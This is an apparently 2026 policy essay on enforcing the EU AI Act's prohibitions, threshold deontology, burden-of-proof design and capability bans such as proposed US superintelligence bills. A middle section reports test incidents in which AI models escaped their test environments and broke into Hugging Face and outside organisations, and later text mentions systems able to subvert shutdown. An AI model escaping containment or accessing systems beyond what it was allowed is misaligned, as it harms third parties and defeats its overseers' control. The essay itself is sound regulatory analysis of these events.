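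The experiment is weaker evidence about an employer that wants to stay outside the law, because the employer saves the cost of an audit, while an editor gains little from misreading her instructions. Experiments on wilful ignorance are closer to the employer's situation. In a typical game, a participant chooses between $6 and $5 for herself. Her choice also affects what another person receives, but she learns how only through a free button click. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined studies of this kind, with 6,531 participants in total. About 40 per cent declined to find out, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when everyone received it.

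This supports the worry that a duty triggered by knowledge discourages testing, even without a fine. Unlike students in a laboratory, companies have lawyers, face the same regulator repeatedly, and may have a large customer that demands test results whatever the law requires. But someone in the company still decides whether to run the test, and that person may also prefer not to know the result.

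### How companies respond to bans

Companies sometimes react to a ban quickly. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost at once and restored it four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check. The order was temporary and conditional, so it was closer to a suspended licence than to an Article 5 prohibition. It worked because OpenAI wanted Italian customers and knew what it had to change.

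When Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026 over its fake nudes, X restricted the editing of real people's photographs. Reuters reporters who tried the chatbot over the following weeks still obtained sexualised images from most of their prompts, even after telling it that the person didn't consent. An authority that checked only whether X had announced a restriction would have missed this.

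It is hard to find a product that disappeared because of Article 5. HireVue, an American company that sells video interview software, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analyzing applicants' faces. It had found that the images added little to its predictions, and a privacy group had complained about the company to the US Federal Trade Commission. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire a tool for inferring emotions from faces. Both decisions came years before the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work applied, so counting them as effects of the ban would overstate its influence. Its influence is also likely to be understated, because a company's quiet decision not to launch a product leaves no public record.

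Companies also withdraw products that are still legal. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU in 2025, before new transparency rules took effect, and Meta blamed legal uncertainty. Demanding and unclear duties can have much the same effect as a prohibition if the product contributes little to the company's profits.

The most discouraging case is Clearview AI, an American company that has built a face recognition database from billions of photographs collected online and sells searches mainly to police. Between 2022 and 2024, authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands imposed GDPR fines totalling about €96 million, including a French penalty for ignoring an earlier order. They also told the company to stop collecting their residents' data. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that EU law didn't apply to it. In October 2025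 the privacy organisation noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, arguing that authorities had found no way to enforce the fines.

In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit in Illinois by agreeing not to sell access to its database to most private companies in the United States. An American court could enforce that promise. Whether the authority could reach the company's money and customers seems to have mattered more than how strictly the law was worded.

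The AI Act's scraping ban might not change much here, even though it is the Act's purest side-constraint. The Act applies to foreign companies if they supply a system in the EU or if someone uses its output there. If Clearview serves only customers outside the EU, it can probably keep scraping European faces without breaking Article 5. The GDPR has a wider reach in this respect because it can cover foreign companies that monitor people in Europe.

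### Test incidents and the research exemption

The AI Office's first serious dispute is about general-purpose models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Google reported a similar incident in September.

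OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November, Uuk summarised the Commission's questions, which included how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the decision could slip to January and that the Commission officially says only that it is assessing the replies.

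The companies have a reasonable defence, because the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and these incidents happened in tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, calls the Act "product legislation", built around the moment when a product goes on the market. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

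The Commission maintains that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies from the start of a model's large training run until the model is retired. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. That word would have little purpose if nothing before release counted. A provider could reply that the word refers to flaws that arise in development and cause harm later.

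The research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this exception may not help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended the agents to attack Hugging Face. The exemption also protects only tests that take place before release. If a company was already selling one of the models involved, a later test of that model would be hard to treat as research before release.

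Timing may cause the Commission more trouble than the exemption. The attack on Hugging Face took place in July, before the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August. EU law doesn't allow retroactive penalties, so the Commission would probably have to show a failure that continued into August or later, such as an inadequate risk assessment that the company hadn't corrected.

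Withdrawing a model from the market also achieves little if it was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model and now uses another. He would like regulators to specify precautions, perhaps including limits on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. The company controls that access, and an inspector can check it.

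The case would test only the risk-weighted part of the Act. Article 5 does not ban supplying a model that breaks into other companies' computers, so the Commission would have to argue about whether OpenAI and Anthropic had taken adequate precautions. Gori raises the same issue for product liability, where a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. He wonders whether that should be enough, or whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent it.

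Views differ on how well the Office is enforcing the Act. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in September that the Act is "fully enforced" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, thinks enforcement is "not on the level" he would like (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

### No known fines under Article 5

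By early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine or a finding of infringement under Article 5. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) dates enforcement of the bans from 2 August 2026, and notes that it depends on member states appointing authorities and giving them enough resources. By early December, authorities had had four months to enforce the bans, except for the two on sexual images, which had applied for only a few days.

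Even if companies had been breaking Article 5 since August, there would probably be no fine yet, because four months is very short for this kind of case. France's data protection authority issued the first large GDPR fine, €50 million against Google, about eight months after the law began to apply, which was fast. The Digital Services Act applied to the largest platforms from August 2023, and the Commission imposed its first fine under it, on X, in December 2025. The first European fine against Clearview came more than two years after the first major press reports about the company.

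So the absence of fines isn't evidence that the bans work or fail. Authorities may also be dealing with some of the same practices under other laws, as the Hungarian authority did with Budapest Bank's emotion analysis and the Commission is doing with Grok. A company that stops after an informal warning wouldn't appear in a list of fines. Some national authorities have evidently begun work on the bans, since Uuk reports that the board of national AI authorities exchanged experiences with prohibited practices at its November meeting.

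A continued lack of cases would become more informative for breaches that are easy to see. If nudify apps are still easy to buy in the EU at the end of 2027 and nobody has faced a penalty, the likely explanation is weak enforcement. Several years without a case on emotion recognition in job interviews would prove little, because those breaches are harder to see.

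## Laws that combine prohibition and balancing

The EU bans police from using live face recognition unless enough is at stake, for example if someone has kidnapped a child or a terrorist attack is imminent. Moral philosophers defend constraints with the same structure, and two law professors have written one as a formula. Legislators can also combine prohibition with balancing by barring a system until its maker shows that it is safe, or by banning a few dangerous capabilities and regulating everything else according to risk.

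### Constraints that give way

Under threshold deontology, a constraint holds even when breaking it would do more good, but only until enough is at stake. The legal philosopher Michael Moore declared himself a "threshold deontologist" in a 1989 article on torture, as Alexander recounts in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000). On Moore's view, nobody may torture an innocent person to save two or three others from death, but if torture would save enough people, it becomes permissible and perhaps obligatory. (This threshold concerns how much good a breach would do, unlike the probability thresholds for uncertain breaches.)

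The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a fixed threshold from one that rises with the seriousness of the wrong. Under the second version, stepping on a snail requires much less justification than stepping on a baby.

Zamir and Medina (2010), in *Law, Economics, and Morality*, add thresholds to cost-benefit analysis, which on its own could justify killing one person to save two. In their version, an act that breaches a constraint is permissible only if its net benefit exceeds a threshold. A simple formula of this kind is:

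B − H > K + m × H

B is the benefit and H is the harm to the people whose rights the act breaches. K is a fixed amount, and m determines how fast the threshold rises with the harm.

Suppose legislators are considering an exception for the charity that wants to scrape faces so that women can find deepfakes of themselves. They set K at €1 million and m at 2.

| Plan | Benefit | Harm | Net benefit | Threshold | Allowed? |
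|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial | €0.5m | €0.01m | €0.49m | €1.02m | No |
| Full database | €5m | €2m | €3m | €5m | No |
| Full database that helps more women | €8m | €2m | €6m | €5m | Yes |

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve all three. The small trial fails even though its benefit is 50 times the harm, because K rules out wronging people for small gains. Without K, the formula would allow any plan whose benefit was more than three times the harm, which is cost-benefit analysis with a heavier weight on harm. The encyclopedia reports a similar worry, that threshold deontology collapses into a kind of consequentialism.

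Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, doubts that a fixed ratio of lives saved to lives taken can match people's moral judgments. Someone might think it right to kill ten innocent people only if this saved 10,000. At that ratio, killing ten million people with an atomic bomb would have to save ten billion, so it would be wrong even if it saved the whole human race of seven billion.

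### Where to put the threshold

The usual objection to thresholds is that they are arbitrary. If torture becomes permissible at 1,000 lives, a critic can ask why not at 900. Thresholds also lead to strange results just below the line. If 999 people are in danger, someone could pull one more person into danger and then torture an innocent person to save all 1,000. Similarly, the AI Act lets police use live face recognition to find suspects only in serious crimes, which could give them a reason to describe a suspected offence as a more serious one.

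*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) replies to Alexander's complaint that deontologists add thresholds only to escape embarrassing examples. It argues that the more stringent obligation wins on both sides of the threshold. The duty not to torture is more stringent when three lives are at stake, and the duty to save people is more stringent when a million are. This explains why there is a threshold but not where it is, unless someone can measure stringency without first deciding which duty should win.

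Another reply is to replace the single threshold with a range. For example, if breaking the constraint would save between 50 and 100 lives, a person may either respect it or break it. The range still has two edges, though it fits people's uncertainty about cases in the middle. Perhaps the best reply is that doing without thresholds is worse. Someone who accepts constraints but no thresholds has to say that saving any number of lives, however large, could not justify causing one person mild discomfort.

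As with probability thresholds, arbitrariness is less of a problem for a law than for a moral theory. Wonnell's warning about political abuse is more serious for legislators. A government that wants a particular result can adjust the threshold or choose which act counts as the breach. For example, it could treat either scraping faces or banning the scraping as the wrong that needs justification. The exceptions for live face recognition limit this abuse by listing purposes instead of amounts. A police force can't justify scanning a crowd by adding up the money it could save by catching shoplifters, however large the total.

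Like Alexy's weight formula, this one gives too little weight to harm that nobody has measured. If the charity's critics could document only €200,000 of the €2 million, the threshold would fall from €5 million to €1.4 million and the apparent net benefit would rise to €4.8 million. The charity could then go ahead. To prevent this, legislators have to decide who must prove the harm or its absence.

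### Reversing the burden of proof

A state that wants to stop a product normally has to show that something is wrong with it. Lawmakers can reverse this burden of proof and bar the product until its maker shows that it is safe, as they do with new medicines.

Suppose ten companies each have a model, one of which is dangerous, and no test can tell which. If the government has to prove danger, all ten stay on sale and the public is exposed to the dangerous one. Requiring the companies to prove safety would keep that model off the market, but it would also block the nine harmless ones, to the detriment of their makers and customers.

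The burden of proof also affects whether companies want inspectors to understand their models. Suppose market access is worth €50 million to a company, and it could build tools that make its model easier to inspect. If the company has to prove safety, and the tools raise its chance of doing so from 40 to 70 per cent, it should be willing to pay up to €15 million for them. If the government has to prove danger, the same tools might raise its chance of winning from 2 to 10 per cent. Building them would then cost the company €4 million in expected losses, even if the tools were free.

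### Air passengers and self-learning systems

In June 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19) that the state must bear the consequences of ignorance. A Belgian human rights group had challenged the Belgian law that implements an EU directive on airline booking data. The directive requires airlines to send this data to national authorities, which compare it with "pre-determined criteria" to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

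The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It excluded self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review, because authorities have to set the criteria in advance and because opaque results would be hard for officials to review and for passengers to challenge. Mistakes were already common without such systems. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers rejected the match for at least five out of six people the automated screening had identified.

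A government can't justify using a self-learning system by showing that it catches more terrorists, so this part of the judgment works like a ban. For flights within the EU, the Court set a threshold instead. A country may screen all of them only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Otherwise, it must limit screening to particular routes or airports.

The judgment gives authorities a reason to use criteria that people can explain, but they might still avoid doing so. An authority could train a model, freeze it, and have staff approve every later change. Because this model doesn't modify itself, it might satisfy the Court's wording while being as hard to understand as one that does. The Court's concern about effective review would still apply, and a later judgment may have to settle whether the wording or that concern matters more.

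### Licences, and a bill that does the opposite

In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose that companies bear the burden of proof for high-risk AI. A company would need a licence before deployment, and would get one only by demonstrating that its system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. The AI Act will require similar qualities of a system that ranks CVs, but the provider will check them itself and won't need anyone's permission to sell. A provider that found no errors in only 50 tests could then report an error rate of zero, whereas under a licensing system it would have too little evidence to enter the market.

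If a product can't be released until an agency has enough evidence that it is safe, the provider gains by making it easier to examine. But harmless products also have to wait, and delays are harder on small companies than on large ones. Without enough experts to judge the evidence, the delay amounts to a ban. The agency also has to decide how much evidence is enough and what failure rate to tolerate, and both decisions involve balancing.

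In 2026 Anthropic circulated a bill in the US Congress that would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

There are good reasons to make the government prove something before it blocks a model. Blocking can ruin a company, and officials with an easier test to meet could use it against a company whose politics they disliked. But "imminent" is a very demanding condition. A model might be able to help a novice make a pathogen for a year before anyone asked it to, and inspectors who can only sample its behaviour could rarely predict when someone would ask. Most of the harm from what inspectors don't know would fall on the public.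 The company would have no legal incentive to make the model easier to inspect, because doing so could only help the government's case.

Lawmakers can also shift the burden of proof only when a company withholds evidence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer rebuts this. This strongly encourages manufacturers to hand over test results but does little to encourage testing. The directive partly makes up for this by also letting courts presume a defect that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity. It covers injuries and damaged property but not discrimination, so it wouldn't help a job applicant whom a CV ranker had wrongly rejected.

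### Banning conduct or banning capability

Most of Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans conduct, such as scraping facial images or using emotion recognition on employees. A ban on capability instead forbids a system that can do something dangerous, even if no one uses it that way.

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked for both prohibitions and risk-weighted rules in the EU and nineteen countries, none of which is home to a developer of the most advanced models. They found 127 prohibitions, including some in voluntary guidance and in bills that haven't passed. Ninety concern a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the bans on uses are legally binding, compared with only a fifth of the bans on capabilities.

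More than half of the 127 prohibitions do not specify who would detect a breach. The share is higher among absolute bans, where 27 of 39 specify no means of detection. Schwab and colleagues explain that absolute bans are usually in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or bad publicity. Conditional bans tend to belong to regulatory systems that already have supervisors. These figures describe what the texts provide for, not how well they are enforced. Still, they suggest a simple way to combine the two kinds of law, in which the inspectors of high-risk systems also look for breaches of the absolute bans.

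The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open appeal from September 2025, asked governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. It covers some uses but concentrates on capabilities. Independent evaluators would test models before deployment, and an international body would audit compliance. Governments had reached no agreement by August 2026, when Schwab and colleagues published their mapping and reported finding little national law for negotiators to build on. Only one of the prohibitions they matched to the campaign's areas concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerned offensive cyber capabilities. Eight of the Article 5 bans, including the ban on face scraping, fall outside the six areas in which the campaign reports agreement.

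The main argument for banning capabilities is that a developer can test for them before release, whereas an authority usually can't enforce a ban on a use until somebody has broken it. That would be too late if a model had helped someone engineer a pandemic. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, compare red lines with the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable instead of trying to manage them. They also find no consensus on how to model the risks of advanced AI. Nuclear engineers can break an accident down into the failures of individual components and estimate the probability of each, but nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose model might fail. A regulator without reliable probabilities has less reason to trust a risk assessment and less information for deciding where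 a red line should be.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, the most ambitious capability ban so far. It would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). The ban has no exception for benefits, while the pause is closer to a reversed burden of proof because it would last until there was a process for reviewing models.

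Sanders says the companies' own leaders admit that they "do not fully understand the technology" (quoted in Common Dreams). His announcement also mentioned the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), it was unclear how much support the bill would get.

Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence in two ways. One covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Existing models outperform most people at mathematics, programming and translation, and a court would have to decide whether that is a broad range. *Reason* magazine argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise today's AI, and it may well be right if this definition is read literally.

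The other definition covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It describes the danger better, but nobody could safely run a full test of whether a system can overthrow a government. MeriTalk reports that the bill would also prohibit systems able to subvert shutdown commands, an ability developers can at least test in a closed environment. A ban on development could also lead developers to break the law unknowingly, because they find out what a model can do by training it.

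A 2025 Senate bill, *S. 2938*, defines superintelligence more narrowly. According to LegisLetter's summary, the definition covers systems that can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, match or exceed people in most domains, and can potentially modify themselves to get around human control. The bill would set up a federal testing programme, in which the government examines companies' models, and forbid companies to deploy an advanced system without taking part. Compliance with this ban is easy to check.

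Legislators can also ban something that a capability depends on. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. Compliance would be easy to verify because building sites are visible. But the moratorium would also hold back harmless uses of computing, and companies could still train dangerous models in existing data centres.

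Reason reported that in November Casar called a ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would be closer to a ban on conduct, because an inspector could check a company's records to see how it uses AI in its research. But developers already use AI to write code for their next models, so the law would have to specify how much of this to allow.

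### What a capability ban gives up

A capability ban also gives up the capability's lawful uses. A model that finds unknown flaws in software can help criminals break in, but it can also help programmers repair the flaws first. Suppose a capability brings benefits of B, misuse would do harm of H, and a ban on misuse would prevent a share d of that harm. Banning the capability is the better policy, in cost-benefit terms, if:

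(1 − d) × H > B

If a ban on misuse prevents 90 per cent of the harm and the capability brings €10 billion in benefits, banning the capability itself is justified only if misuse would cause more than €100 billion of harm without any ban. A ban on finding software flaws may well fail this test, because so many people need to do it for good reasons. A ban on detailed help with making a pathogen probably passes, since few people have a legitimate need for it and a single misuse could kill millions.

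This calculation also shows that capability bans and side-constraints have different justifications. Nobody is wronged while a model that could help someone make a pathogen sits unused on a server, so the reason for banning it is the risk, even if the ban is absolute. Tenenbaum might reply that training a model nobody can control is itself a wrongful kind of act, like driving across farmland where children might be playing. But the driver in his example may cross once strict rules keep the children away, and a developer could likewise ask for permission once it had reliable controls. By contrast, an employer who uses software to read applicants' emotions does something to each of them, and better controls on the software wouldn't remove that objection.
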